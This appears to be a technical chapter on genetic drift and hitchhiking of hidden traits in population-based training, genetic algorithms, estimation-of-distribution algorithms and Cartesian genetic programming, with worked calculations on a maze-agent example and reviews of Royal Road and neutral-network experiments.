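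To find the rate of drift, count the pairs of agents that share a parent after one round, treating an agent that stayed as its own parent. Each of the m copies shares a parent with exactly one agent that stayed, its source, which gives m pairs. The copies also form m(m − 1)/2 pairs among themselves. Each copy has m possible sources, so two copies have the same source with probability 1/m, which adds (m − 1)/2 pairs on average. The total is (3m − 1)/2 out of N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs. Two agents picked at random therefore share a parent with probability

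c = (3m − 1) / (N(N − 1))

For N = 20 and m = 4, c is 11/380, or about 0.029, so diversity falls by 2.9% per round and halves in about 24 rounds. A population that starts with ten As and ten Bs takes about 48 rounds on average to lose one of the two variants.

The ancestry of the whole population takes longer to converge. Two lineages traced backwards meet after 1/c rounds on average, about 35. Starting from all 20 agents, many lineages merge within the first few rounds because so many pairs could meet, and the last two lineages take more than half of the total time to meet. Buss and Clote give Möhle's formula for the average time back to the common ancestor, 2(1 − 1/N)/c, which is about 66 rounds here. The standard deviation is about 37 rounds, so two runs with the same settings can differ widely.

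The same calculation for other population sizes, with a fifth of the agents replaced each round, gives:

| Agents | Chance of a shared parent per round | Rounds for diversity to halve | Average rounds back to one ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.056 | 12 | 32 |
| 20 | 0.029 | 24 | 66 |
| 40 | 0.015 | 47 | 132 |
| 80 | 0.007 | 93 | 266 |

PBT copies agents whole, so once every agent descends from one ancestor, none of the differences among the starting agents remain in any trait. Any variation still present must have arisen later. With one to ten million agent steps between copying checks, 66 rounds take 66 to 660 million steps per agent.

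A common ancestor is therefore weak evidence that the ancestor was any better than the others. Buss and Clote mention the "Mitochondrial Eve" hypothesis that all living people inherited their mitochondrial DNA, which mothers pass on, from one woman who lived about 200,000 years ago. She need not have had any advantage, because copying in a finite population produces such an ancestor even without selection. Drift would eventually have produced the two PBT family trees that converged on a single starting agent, but selection would probably have done so sooner, since the agents in those runs differed in score.

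The calculation simplifies PBT by treating copying as synchronous, whereas copying is asynchronous in the version that Jaderberg and colleagues used. If copies happen one at a time, and chance reorders the ranking before each, every copy gives one pair out of 190 a shared parent. Four copies then give a c of about 0.021, and diversity halves in about 33 rounds. The synchronous version gives a higher c, 0.029, because it draws all four copies from the same four agents.

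Real rankings probably don't reshuffle completely between checks. If a few agents stay near the top for many rounds, they supply most of the copies, and diversity usually falls faster than either figure suggests. An agent with a lasting, heritable advantage can take over much sooner, and its hidden traits spread with it.

### New variation from training

Training keeps changing agents, and some of the changes affect hidden traits. Suppose that a hidden trait changes on each lineage with probability u per round, and that every change produces a variant that no other agent has. To find how often two agents differ, trace their lineages backwards. In any round there is a chance of about 2u that one of the two lineages changed, and a chance of c that they meet in a shared parent. The agents differ if the trace reaches a change before it reaches the shared parent, so in the long run

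H ≈ 2u / (2u + c)

For 20 agents under the synchronous rule, with u = 0.01, H is 0.02/0.049, or 0.41, so two agents picked at random differ in the trait about four times in ten. They differ about 6% of the time at u = 0.001 and almost 90% of the time at u = 0.1. The two processes balance at H = 0.5, when u is half of c, which for 20 agents means one change per lineage every 69 rounds. At u = 0.01, H rises with population size, from 0.26 for ten agents to 0.73 for 80.

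LibreTexts points out that the balance maintains a level of diversity but not any particular variant. Old variants keep disappearing and new ones replace them. A useful hidden trait present at round 100 may be gone by round 300, even if the population is still just as varied.

A trait with only two forms needs a slightly different formula, because a second change can turn a B back into an A. If changes in each direction have probability u, the long-run probability that two agents differ is about 2u/(4u + c). This is 0.29 at u = 0.01 and cannot exceed 0.5 for any u. An engineer comparing measured diversity with the theory therefore has to determine first how many variants the test can distinguish.

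Both formulas also assume that changes on different lineages are independent. This may not hold for gradient training, because all agents learn from the same kind of maze and could acquire the same new habit at about the same time. They would then differ less than predicted. The value of u surely varies between traits. It will be high for a response that training keeps modifying and low for a response that depends on weights that have stopped changing. One could estimate u for a trait by training agents for several rounds without copying and testing for the trait before and after.

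### What determines the effective population size

For any copying rule, the effective population size is one divided by the probability that two agents share a parent. For the 20 PBT agents, that probability is 0.029, which gives the earlier figure of about 35. Buss and Clote describe a rule in which every parent produces two offspring and a random half of all the offspring survive. No parent can have more than two surviving offspring, and the effective size is 2N − 1, nearly twice the actual size N.

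Rogers and Prügel-Bennett, in *Genetic Drift in Genetic Algorithm Selection Schemes* (1999), found a formula that covers all such rules. Let n be the number of copies that an agent has in the next population (counting the agent itself if it survives), and let V be the variance of n across agents. Since the population size is constant, n averages 1. If the copying ignores scores, one application of the rule multiplies the expected variance of scores by

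1 − V/(N − 1)

They derived this for the variance of scores, but under neutral copying the same algebra applies to any heritable quantity, including a hidden trait. V is zero when every agent leaves exactly one copy, so no diversity is lost, and drift speeds up as V grows, which happens when some agents leave many copies and others none. For the PBT round, V is (3m − 1)/N, or 0.55 with 20 agents, and the formula gives a loss of 2.9% per round, the same as counting pairs.

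Rogers and Prügel-Bennett compared several rules used in genetic algorithms. To make the rules comparable, they measured the loss under each over as many selections as the population has members. The table gives approximate losses for large N, with half-lives for a population of 100. The last row applies their formula to PBT.

| Copying rule | Loss of diversity per N copies | Copies needed to halve diversity, in units of N |
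|---|---|---|
| Parents and offspring compete, random half survives | 1/(2N) | 138 |
| Whole population replaced (Wright-Fisher) | 1/N | 69 |
| Half of the population replaced at a time | 1.5/N | 46 |
| One agent replaced at a time (Moran) | 2/N | 35 |
| PBT, lowest fifth copies highest fifth | about 3/N | 23 |

PBT drifts slowly per round because it copies few agents, although each copy removes more diversity than under any of the other rules. With 20 agents, PBT replaces four per round and loses 2.9% of diversity. It would lose 1.8% if the copies could come from anywhere in the population. PBT loses more because only the top four agents are copied, and none of those four can be replaced in the same round.

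Rogers and Prügel-Bennett checked the formulas by simulating neutral copying in a population of 100 with normally distributed starting scores, averaging over 10,000 runs. The simulated variance followed the predicted curves for all the rules they tested. Their formulas also cover evolution strategies in the older sense, where N parents and sN offspring compete for N places, with s between 0 and 1. The loss per N offspring is then about 2/((1 + s)²N), which falls from 2/N with one offspring at a time to 1/(2N) with as many offspring as parents.

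Splitting a population into groups also changes drift. Suppose an engineer splits the 20 agents into two groups of ten, each with five As, and allows copying only within a group. Diversity within each group halves in 12 rounds rather than 24. But each group is equally likely to end up with A or B, so in half of all runs the two groups end up with different traits, and the population keeps both as long as the groups stay separate. Occasional copying between groups eventually eliminates one trait, but the rarer the copying, the longer both last. Some methods for maintaining different variants use separate groups for this reason.

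A temporary drop in population size can leave diversity low long after numbers recover. In an example from LibreTexts, biologists took the last 18 wild black-footed ferrets into captivity, and seven of them reproduced. The wild population later recovered to more than 300, but its genetic diversity remained low because all the ferrets descended from those seven. Restarting a run of 20 agents from two saved checkpoints, with ten copies of each, has a similar effect. Two agents picked at random then have a 47% chance of coming from the same checkpoint. If the choice of checkpoints was unrelated to the hidden trait, the restart removes as much of the trait's diversity as about 22 ordinary rounds.

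### Drift in genetic algorithms

Computer scientists have studied drift in genetic algorithms mostly because it can end a search too early. In 1987, David Goldberg and Philip Segrest analysed a genetic algorithm with a single binary gene as a Markov chain, which lists the possible states of the population (here, the number of individuals with each version of the gene) and the probability of moving between them. These probabilities can be used to calculate how long a population takes to become uniform. Mahfoud's *Finite Markov Chain Models of an Alternative Selection Strategy* used the same approach to predict the expected drift time under Boltzmann tournament selection, and confirmed the model by simulation. Mahfoud tracked classes of equivalent individuals instead of individual strings, which is similar to grouping policies by a hidden trait.

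Some genetic algorithms, unlike PBT, use crossover to combine genes from two parents. *On the mean convergence time of evolutionary algorithms without selection and mutation* (Asoh and Mühlenbein, 1994) derives exact formulas for the average time for drift alone to make a population uniform. With binary genes and uniform crossover, which picks each gene from either parent at random, this time is almost proportional to the population size and to the logarithm of the number of genes. The paper's simulations agreed with the calculation.

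Under uniform crossover, each gene has its own line of descent, so genes become fixed at different times, and the population is uniform only when the last one is fixed. In a large set of genes, the number still varying shrinks by a factor of about e every N generations, so the time to uniformity grows with the logarithm of the number of genes. Ten times as many genes take about 2.3N generations longer, or 46 generations for a population of 20. In PBT, all of an agent's traits come from the same source, so the number of traits doesn't affect how long copying takes to remove the original variation.

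Drift also affects how well a search performs. Rogers and Prügel-Bennett ran a genetic algorithm on OneMax, a test problem in which the score is the number of ones in a string of bits. They used 50 strings of 96 bits, weak tournament selection, uniform crossover, and a mutation rate of one bit per string on average. They compared rules that differed only in how many strings they replaced at a time. Selection was equally strong under all the rules, so the average score rose equally fast at first. Replacing one string at a time then used up the variance in scores soonest, and the average score levelled off lowest. Drift affected even bits that counted towards the score, because selection on each bit was weak.

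Harvey's *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks* (1993) re-examines a related case, a simulation by Hinton and Nowlan in which genes either set the connections of a small network or left them as question marks for learning to settle. Many question marks remained after the population had solved the task, although an individual with more connections correctly set would have learned faster. Harvey attributes this to drift, because the remaining advantage of a correct gene was too small to stop question marks from replacing it across the population by chance.

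More drift is not always worse. Rogers and Prügel-Bennett note that when selection is weak, an algorithm that replaces one member at a time can use half the computation to reproduce the behaviour of one that replaces the whole population, if its settings are rescaled. Whether equal scores lead to drift depends on how the algorithm turns scores into copies, and Gulayeva and colleagues compare two methods. Roulette-wheel selection spins a wheel N times, with slots proportional to the scores, and picks one winner per spin. When all scores are equal, this is exactly the Wright-Fisher model. Stochastic universal sampling spins the wheel once and reads off N equally spaced winners. With equal scores, every individual gets exactly one copy, so V is zero and drift stops.

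Gulayeva and colleagues measure drift by the "noise takeover time", the number of generations until a population becomes uniform when all scores are equal and only selection acts. For some selection rules this time is infinite. In a search over policies, though, measured scores would rarely be exactly equal, because each includes some luck. Under stochastic universal sampling, a lucky agent would have an expected number of copies slightly above one and would sometimes get two, while an unlucky one would sometimes get none. Drift would therefore return, but more weakly than under roulette-wheel selection.

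Researchers can also miss drift because of how they measure it. Hutter and Legg (2006), in *Fitness Uniform Optimization*, proposed a selection rule that keeps a wide spread of scores in the population. It picks a score at random from the range present and copies an individual whose score is closest to it. They observe that drift can still occur among individuals with equal scores, but a measure based on the variance of scores would show very little of it. In the maze example, if A and B score the same, a population could lose A entirely without any change in the spread of scores, so an engineer who monitors only that spread would miss the loss.

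### Searches that store probabilities

Some evolutionary searches keep a table of probabilities between iterations instead of a population. In the simplest estimation-of-distribution algorithms (EDAs), each candidate solution is a string of bits, and the algorithm stores the probability that each bit is 1. Each iteration, it samples some strings, scores them, and moves the probabilities towards the bits of the better ones. The probability for a bit that has no effect on the score still moves, because by chance the better strings contain more ones or more zeros at that position.

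Doerr and Zheng (2019), in *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs*, proved how long a neutral bit takes to settle on one value when its probability starts at one half. They studied three algorithms:

- The univariate marginal distribution algorithm (UMDA) sets each probability to the share of ones among the μ best strings. The expected time to settle grows in proportion to μ.
- Population-based incremental learning (PBIL) moves each probability only part of the way towards that share, by a learning rate ρ. The time grows in proportion to μ/ρ².
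- The compact genetic algorithm samples two strings, and wherever they differ it moves the probability by 1/K towards the better one. The time grows in proportion to K² and is at most 4K² on average.

These results can be converted to effective sizes by comparison with the Wright-Fisher model, in which one generation changes a trait's share p with variance p(1 − p)/N. With p as the current probability, Doerr and Zheng's variances per iteration are p(1 − p)/μ for UMDA, ρ²p(1 − p)/μ for PBIL and 2p(1 − p)/K² for the compact algorithm. The effective sizes, measured in iterations, are therefore μ, μ/ρ² and K²/2. For a neutral bit, the compact algorithm is identical to the Moran model. The probability goes up or down by 1/K with chance p(1 − p) each, just as the number of As among K agents goes up or down by one. With K = 100, the bit takes about 6,900 iterations on average to settle, well within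 the proven limit of 40,000.

They also bounded the chance of early loss. In the compact algorithm, there is at least a 1 − 2 exp(−γ²K²/(2T)) chance that the probability of a 1 at a neutral position stays within γ of one half for the first T iterations. For K = 100, there is at least a 95% chance that it stays between one quarter and three quarters for 84 iterations. If a 1 is never worse than a 0 at some position, the probability of a 1 there is no more likely to drop to a low value by a given iteration than at a neutral position. Someone choosing K or μ can therefore use the neutral case as the worst case for losing a useful bit.

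Traits with more than two forms require a more careful proof. *Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms for Multi-Valued Decision Variables* (2023) extends the analysis to variables with r possible values, each starting with probability 1/r. Applying Doerr and Zheng's method directly would make drift appear about r times stronger than the new bound shows. The new proof accounts for how little a small probability varies from one iteration to the next.

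Adjusting the learning rate gives some control over drift. Doerr and Zheng extend their lower bounds to the cross-entropy method, a relative of PBIL that can change its learning rate during the run. Each iteration multiplies the expected value of p(1 − p) for a neutral bit by 1 − ρ²/μ, where ρ is the learning rate at that iteration. If ρ falls as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and μ is 10, about 84% of the initial value remains however long the run continues. But as ρ falls, the search responds less to new scores, so it learns more slowly which bits affect the score.

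## How hidden traits spread when a winning agent is copied whole

Suppose one of the 20 maze agents finds a quicker way round corners and also happens to push at locked doors (trait B). A weaker agent that copies it receives all its weights, including those that determine what it does at a locked door. Every copy therefore corners faster and pushes at locked doors, even though the two behaviours are unrelated.

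A hidden trait hitchhikes when it spreads because agents inherit it together with something that raises the score. Biologists use the word for a gene variant that becomes common because it lies near a useful one on the same DNA, and they call the rapid spread of the useful variant a selective sweep. Sexual reproduction reshuffles DNA, so a sweep mostly affects the useful variant's close neighbours. Population-based training (PBT) copies an agent's weights whole, without mixing in another agent's, so every trait stored in them can hitchhike.

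### How fast a winner takes over

Suppose the fast-cornering agent and all its descendants always rank above everyone else. At first it holds one of the top four places, so each of the bottom four has a one in four chance of copying it, and on average one does. The lineage then holds two of the top places and gains two copies on average. Once it has four members, it holds all the top places and supplies every copy, so it grows by four a round. With average luck, it grows from 1 member to 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 and then 20, the whole population, in six rounds. However, there is a 32% chance that nobody copies the winner in the first round. Allowing for such luck, takeover takes 6.6 rounds on average, while drift alone takes about 66 to leave a single ancestor.

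If the cornering skill is equally likely to arise in any agent, and half the agents have trait A, the winner has trait A half the time. The odds that A takes over the population are therefore 50:50, as they are under drift. But the sweep eliminates one of the two traits in six or seven rounds, while drift takes about 48 rounds on average.

In any one run, a sweep can make a neutral trait look useful. If the winner has trait B, all eight members of its lineage after three rounds push at doors. The other 12 agents are still split almost evenly, so about 68% of the population now has trait B. The correlation between trait B and belonging to the leading lineage is about 0.55. An engineer testing the agents at this point could easily conclude that pushing at doors improves navigation. Repeating the run from new starting weights would expose the mistake, because the winner would have trait A in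 half of the repeats.

Even a mildly harmful trait can spread this way. Among 200 agents, selection would gradually remove a version of B that lowered the score by 0.02 standard deviations. But if an agent with that version also scored one standard deviation higher because of its cornering, its lineage could still take over. Afterwards no agent would have trait A, so selection could not favour it until training produced it again.

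Most useful changes don't make an agent rank first every time, and many disappear before they spread. Under the usual approximations for selection combined with drift, an agent whose lineage scores 0.18 standard deviations above the rest has about a 30% chance of taking over a population of 20, compared with 5% for an agent with no advantage. A successful takeover takes about 47 rounds. With an advantage of half a standard deviation, the chance rises to about two in three and a successful takeover takes about 25 rounds.

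Training between rounds can separate a hidden trait from the advantage it arrived with, but a fast sweep leaves little time for this. If the trait has a 1% chance of changing on a lineage in each round, it has a 6% chance of changing within six rounds and a 48% chance within 66.

Improvements usually come one after another, and each can start a new sweep. If a fast, complete sweep occurs every T rounds on average, two lineages traced backwards may meet either by drift, with the shared-parent probability c per round, or in a sweep, with a probability of about 1/T. The long-run chance that two agents differ in a hidden trait becomes

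H ≈ 2u / (2u + c + 1/T)

where u is again the rate at which the trait changes. With u = 0.01 and a sweep every 20 rounds, H is 0.20 for 20 agents and 0.26 for 80. Without sweeps it would be 0.41 and 0.73. A larger population therefore protects hidden diversity much less well when sweeps are frequent. It may also find improvements more often, which would make sweeps more frequent still.

### The family trees in the original PBT experiments

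Jaderberg and colleagues drew two family trees, one for a population of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images, and one for a population of agents playing an Atari game. In each, only one founder's lineage survived. They explain that each agent copies only one other agent, so the number of founding lineages can fall but never rise. This explanation does not depend on the founder being better than the rest. They also note that rich sub-populations survived for a long time in both runs before a single lineage remained.

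The GAN experiments trained 45 networks for a million steps each, with a copying check every 5,000 steps, or 200 rounds in total. Under truncation selection, the shared-ancestor formula gives an average of 149 rounds for drift alone to leave one founder, and under standard theory the chance of this happening within 200 rounds is about 80%. So we would expect a single ancestor even if all 45 networks had been equally good. Jaderberg and colleagues also ran GANs with binary tournaments, and if the tree comes from one of those runs, the average for drift falls to 86 rounds.

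The Atari tree is harder to interpret because Jaderberg and colleagues do not state its population size or the exact interval between checks. They trained populations of 10, 20, 40 and 80 on Atari. Agents trained for 250 million steps, with checks every one to ten million steps, so there could have been anywhere from 25 to 250 rounds. A population of 80 would take about 266 rounds on average to descend from a single founder by drift alone. After only 25 rounds, about ten of its founders would still have descendants, so a single ancestor would be strong evidence of selection. After 250 rounds, drift alone would have left one founder in about 56% of runs. With 20 agents and 250 rounds, a single ancestor would be almost certain even without selection.

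The sub-populations that lasted are more informative than the single founder. A lineage that always ranked first would take over a population of 45 or 80 agents in about eight rounds, so neither run seems to have had such a leader early on. Small advantages, frequent changes of leader, and drift would each fit the trees. In the Atari run, some copies also scored far below their parents just after PBT had changed their hyperparameters, even late in training. Such copies slow a takeover because they fall to the bottom of the ranking and soon copy another agent.

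We can't tell from either tree which hidden traits spread. The founders were untrained networks with few habits to pass on, so most of the final agents' behaviour must have developed later. To judge whether the final agents inherited a learned habit, such as pushing at doors, from the same agent, we need to know when they last shared an ancestor. If that was late in training, they probably inherited most of their habits from that ancestor, but if it was early, they may have learned different ones since.

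### The cost of keeping the founding lineages

PBT could avoid hitchhiking in the weights by never copying them. Jaderberg and colleagues tested this and the opposite arrangement with populations of 20 agents on four levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional navigation and memory tasks. The table shows their results averaged over the four levels.

| What a losing agent copies | Average score | Founding lineages of weights |
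|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random search) | 57.5 | All 20 survive |
| Hyperparameters only | 43.4 | All 20 survive |
| Weights only | 55.3 | Number falls over time |
| Weights and hyperparameters | 68.4 | Number falls over time |

Random search starts each agent with random hyperparameters, does not intervene during training, and reports the best agent at the end. It keeps all 20 lineages and scores about 11 points lower than full PBT. Copying only hyperparameters also keeps the lineages but scores 25 points lower. This may be because hyperparameters work well with the weights they developed alongside but less well for an agent at another stage of training.

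The results for copying only weights are mixed. Jaderberg and colleagues report some gain, but level by level, it beat random search on two of four levels and lost on the other two. On one memory level it also beat full PBT, 56.0 to 53.2. They give one number per level and no measure of how much repeated runs varied, so small differences mean little. The advantage of full PBT over random search is better supported, since with 40 agents it scored higher on 12 of 15 levels.

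Full PBT scores higher partly because it spreads lucky discoveries. Jaderberg and colleagues note that it soon made many copies of agents that were lucky in exploring an environment, so the whole population benefited from what a few had found. Those copies would also have inherited the lucky agents' hidden traits.

In a small population, copies of one lucky agent can replace the others before they have explored much. On the Atari game Amidar, full PBT with ten agents averaged 1,511 points and random search averaged 1,742, a gap well within the variation between runs. With 80 agents, PBT averaged 3,018 and random search 2,055.

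Random search also ends with one chosen agent, which could have either trait A or trait B, but keeping the lineages separate leaves the engineer a choice. If someone thinks of testing a locked door on the last day of training, 20 separate lineages may still include agents of both kinds, while a population that has just been through a sweep probably includes only one kind.

### Hitchhiking on the Royal Road

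The clearest experiments on hitchhiking in artificial search use strings of bits instead of neural networks. In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) designed a problem that they expected to suit a genetic algorithm. Each candidate is a string of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block earns 8 points when all its bits are 1, and nothing otherwise. Completing neighbouring blocks earns an extra 16 points for a pair, 32 for a group of four and 64 for all eight. In principle, crossover should combine completed blocks from different strings and quickly produce the highest-scoring string.

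Researchers ran a population of 128 strings 50 times with extra rewards for pairs and groups of four, and 50 times without them. They expected the rewards to act as stepping stones, but the population took an average of 590 generations to find the best string with the rewards and 427 without them.

They traced the delay to hitchhiking. A string with a completed pair scores 32, while a string with one completed block elsewhere scores only 8. Descendants of the 32-point string soon fill the population, and they inherit all its other bits, including many zeros. Strings with a completed block elsewhere become rarer and sometimes disappear, and the search then has to find that block again.

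These zeros are neutral when they hitchhike, because changing one zero to a 1 in an unfinished block that contains several doesn't change the score. The harm comes later, when progress depends on completing that block and few strings are close to doing so.

In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest used a simpler version with no extra rewards and compared the genetic algorithm with methods that hold only one string. The genetic algorithm needed 61,334 evaluations on average to find the best string. A method that flips one random bit at a time, and keeps the change if the score stays the same or rises, needed 6,179. This method had no population for a winner to take over, and it never lost a completed block because any flip inside one lowered the score.

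Two hill climbers that accepted only improvements did not find the best string within 256,000 evaluations. In *Fitness Landscapes*, Mitchell and Forrest attribute this to the problem's plateaus, where many strings have the same score. A method can cross a plateau only if it accepts changes that leave the score the same.

Mitchell and colleagues analysed an idealised genetic algorithm to find out how fast one could be without hitchhiking. It draws a new random string every time. When a string contains a block it has not yet found, it adds that block to a saved string and discards the other bits. For eight blocks, their formula gives about 700 evaluations, and the real algorithm needed almost 90 times as many. The idealised version can't be used in practice because it requires advance knowledge of which blocks matter.

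Mitchell and colleagues attribute the real algorithm's slowness "at least in part" to hitchhiking. Comparing the real and ideal versions does not show how much of the slowness hitchhiking causes, because the ideal version also has perfect information and does not have to evaluate a whole population every generation.

They then tried to reduce hitchhiking by raising the population to 2,000, making each step up in score much smaller, and putting 24 bits with no effect on the score between neighbouring blocks. Hitchhiking fell considerably, and the population kept copies of all eight blocks throughout each run. Because they made all three changes together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

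On a larger problem with 128 bits and no filler, Mitchell and colleagues used 500 strings, small steps in score, and more crossover points. The genetic algorithm reached the second and third of four levels much faster than the method that flips single bits, and it reached the third about twice as often. Neither method reached the fourth within a million evaluations. Weaker selection can therefore reduce hitchhiking, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that it must stay strong enough to preserve the useful blocks already found.

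### How crossover separates traits

In these experiments, crossover limited the damage from hitchhiking but did not prevent it. Without crossover, the 1992 algorithm took an average of 1,022 generations instead of 590. When two strings cross, the offspring takes the bits up to a random cut from one parent and the rest from the other. If the cut falls between a completed block and a zero elsewhere, the offspring can inherit the block without the zero.

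Distance matters a great deal. Mitchell and colleagues crossed 70% of pairs at one of 63 possible cuts. Two neighbouring bits therefore end up in different offspring in about 1% of matings, and two bits that are 32 places apart in about 36%. If r is this probability, a useful bit still has its original companion after t matings with unrelated strings with probability

(1 − r)ᵗ

The 1992 experiments capped each string's expected offspring at 1.5 per generation, so a lineage starting from one string would typically need at least 12 generations to fill the population. After 12 matings, a bit next to the useful one has an 87% chance of still being with it, while a bit 32 places away has less than a 1% chance. In practice the bits stay together longer, because towards the end of a sweep most partners carry the same bits and crossing them changes nothing. This would explain why the slowdown was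 worst for blocks close to the successful one.

Suppose one gene determined how an agent takes corners and another determined whether it does A or B at a locked door. If agents reproduced in pairs and their offspring drew each gene from either parent at random, the two genes would be separated half the time. A better cornering gene could then take over a large population and leave the shares of A and B close to where they started. PBT copies the winning agent whole, so the recombination rate r is zero. The winner's locked-door behavior spreads along with its cornering, and the other behavior disappears.

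Crossover also allows improvements from different agents to combine. If one agent learns to corner well and another learns to judge narrow gaps, PBT can copy either agent, but copying can't combine their skills. The better lineage replaces the other, and the population may have to learn the lost skill again. The Royal Road populations had to rediscover lost blocks for much the same reason, even though they had crossover.

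### Why crossover is hard for neural networks

A network's weights can also be written as a list, but cutting and joining two lists rarely combines two skills, partly because networks can store the same skill in different places. Suppose two agents each have a layer with one unit that detects walls on the left and one that detects walls on the right, but in opposite orders. An offspring that takes its first unit from one parent and its second from the other may get two left-wall detectors and no right-wall detector, and so walk into walls that both parents would avoid. A layer of only ten units has about 3.6 million equivalent orders, so two networks trained from different starting weights will rarely match. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a general problem for genetic algorithms, in which crossing good but incompatible solutions creates "useless hybrids".

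A useful skill and a hidden trait may also depend on the same weights. If the weights that steer an agent along ordinary walls also make it push at locked doors, copying only some of the weights cannot transfer the steering skill without the door behaviour. Policies written as programs are easier to divide, because a rule for locked doors may occupy its own few lines, which a rewrite can replace without changing the rest.

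Networks that descend from a recent common ancestor usually still have matching units, so combining them is more likely to work. Model merging, which often averages the weights of related networks, benefits from this. But close relatives also tend to share their hidden traits. After an agent that pushes at doors sweeps the population, nearly all the agents that are easiest to combine push at doors.

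PBT can more easily copy an agent's weights without its hyperparameters. Stepleton, Pascanu and colleagues (2018) did this in *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* while testing a new kind of memory for game-playing agents. They trained nine agents for 30,000 episodes each. Every agent then picked another at random and copied its weights if the other's scores over the last 3,000 episodes were significantly higher. The copying agent kept its own hyperparameters, so successful weights could spread among agents with different settings.

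A hidden trait in the weights still spreads under this rule. A lineage that beat all the others every time would take over the nine agents in about five such comparisons on average. The large number of episodes also lets the test reliably detect a gap of about 0.07 standard deviations of a single episode's score, compared with 1.25 with ten episodes, so even a slight real advantage can start a sweep.

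Dalibard and Jaderberg's FIRE PBT separates weights from hyperparameters to stop PBT from lowering the learning rate too early. Extra workers take weights from one agent and hyperparameters from another, train the combination, and measure how fast it improves. If it does significantly better than the agent that supplied the hyperparameters, that agent adopts the newly trained weights. This lets weights survive that look worse now but have more room to improve. On ImageNet, FIRE PBT reached 76.5% test accuracy, almost matching the hand-tuned schedule. Each transfer still copies the weights whole, including any hidden traits, such as what the agent would do at a locked door.

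## How mutation creates equal-scoring variants in genetic algorithms and program search

Genetic algorithms and program searches rely on mutation to change their candidates, whereas PBT relies on training. A mutation can give a lineage a new hidden trait without lowering its score, and a long series of neutral mutations can take the lineage far from where it started.

### Neutral networks

A neutral network is a group of variants with the same score in which a series of single mutations can turn any member into any other without changing the score. Variants with the same score belong to separate networks if no such series connects them. The term is unrelated to neural networks. In *Scuba Search*, Verel, Collard and Clergue (2007) call the number of equal-scoring variants within one mutation of a given variant its neutral degree.

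Suppose a maze-running program can contain three optional lines, and each mutation adds or removes one of them at random. Line 1 stores the direction of the last turn, line 2 works out the opposite direction, and line 3 uses the result to get out of dead ends. The program crashes and scores 0 if it has line 2 without line 1, or line 3 without line 2. It scores 1 with none of the lines, line 1 only, or lines 1 and 2. It scores 2 with all three.

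A search that accepts only improvements never leaves the starting program, because adding line 1 doesn't raise the score and adding line 2 or line 3 first causes a crash. If the search also accepts equal scores, the lineage moves at random among the three programs that score 1 until it adds line 3. This takes 18 mutations on average from the start, 15 once the program has line 1, and 9 once it has lines 1 and 2. The three programs form a neutral network, with neutral degrees of 1, 2 and 1.

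The Royal Road hill climber that accepted equal scores succeeded for the same reason. Verel and colleagues tested the idea on artificial problems with 64-bit strings, where they could control how often scores tied. A string's neighbours were the 64 strings that differed from it by one bit. With many ties, a typical string had about 17 neighbours with the same score, and with few ties it had almost none. An ordinary hill climber checked all 64 neighbours, moved to the best, and stopped when none was better. A method called Netcrawler flipped one random bit at a time, 300 times, and kept each change unless the score fell. When ties were common, Netcrawler found better strings on average, even though at one typical setting the hill climber made 807 evaluations to Netcrawler's 300.

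The paper's own method, Scuba Search, did better still. It moves to an equal-scoring neighbour only if that neighbour's best neighbour scores higher than the current string's best neighbour. It took about 15,000 evaluations at the same setting. A hill climber that looked two mutations ahead used about 28,000 and found worse strings, so the number of evaluations alone doesn't explain Scuba Search's advantage.

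### Cartesian genetic programming

Much of the research on neutral walks concerns Cartesian genetic programming (CGP), which Miller and Thomson described in 2000. A CGP genome is a list of nodes. Each node applies a function to program inputs or to the results of other nodes, and each program output is the result of one node. Nodes that no output depends on are inactive. *Neuroevolution in Deep Learning* (Galván, 2021) gives an example from image recognition in which the fifth gene of a genome has no part in the neural network that the genome describes, so any mutation of that gene leaves the network unchanged.

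Inactive nodes can affect an agent's behaviour later. Suppose a maze agent's genome contains an inactive group of nodes that detects locked doors. Mutations can rearrange the group for hundreds of generations without changing what the agent does. Then a single mutation makes an active node read from the group, and the agent's behaviour at locked doors changes immediately.

The standard CGP search rule is (1+λ), usually with λ = 4. A single parent produces four mutated children, and the best of the five becomes the next parent. If the best child ties with the parent, the child replaces it. Suppose that 30% of children score the same as their parent and none scores higher. At least one of the four then ties in 76% of generations, and a child replaces the parent. If one equal-scoring child in 20 differs from its parent in what it does at a locked door, that behaviour changes about once every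 26 generations. A rule that favoured the parent in a tie would preserve the original behaviour until a child scored higher. OpenEvolve's grid is closer to this rule because it rejects ties.

*Evolving Graphs with Semantic Neutral Drift* (Atkinson, Plump and Stepney, 2018) reviews Turner and Miller's distinction between explicit and implicit neutral walks. CGP researchers call both "neutral drift", though neither involves drift in a population. An explicit walk changes only inactive nodes, so behaviour stays the same until something activates them. An implicit walk changes active nodes without affecting the score, and it can change a hidden trait immediately if the test doesn't cover the situation in which the difference appears.

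### The dispute over whether neutrality helps a search

Most of the Cartesian genetic programming studies that Atkinson and colleagues review found a benefit from neutral drift. Vassilev and Miller (2000) evolved digital circuits and had significantly more success when an equal-scoring child could replace its parent. Miller and Smith (2006) improved performance by adding redundant material to the genome. Turner and Miller (2015) isolated explicit neutral walks and found that they gave a benefit beyond that of implicit ones.

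A claim about harder problems has held up less well. In *Finding Needles in Haystacks Is Not Hard with Neutrality*, Yu and Miller (2002) used CGP to search for circuits that detect whether an even number of inputs are on. The circuits used only two kinds of gate: XOR, which is on when its two inputs differ, and EQ, which is on when they match. Such a circuit gives the right answer for all combinations of inputs, for none of them, or for exactly half. Most are half right, so the search has to cross an enormous plateau of equal-scoring circuits with almost no guidance from the score. With 12 inputs, CGP succeeded in more than 55 of 100 runs of at most 10,000 iterations each. Yu and Miller concluded that the search needed more neutral mutations than beneficial ones to find a solution.

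Solutions are less rare than the paper's title suggests. A formula built from these gates solves the problem if each of the 12 inputs appears an odd number of times and the formula has an odd number of EQ gates. For a random formula with 100 places for inputs, the first condition holds with probability 1/2,048 and the second with probability 1/2, so about one formula in 4,096 is a solution. Ten thousand random formulas of this size would include at least one solution about 91% of the time.

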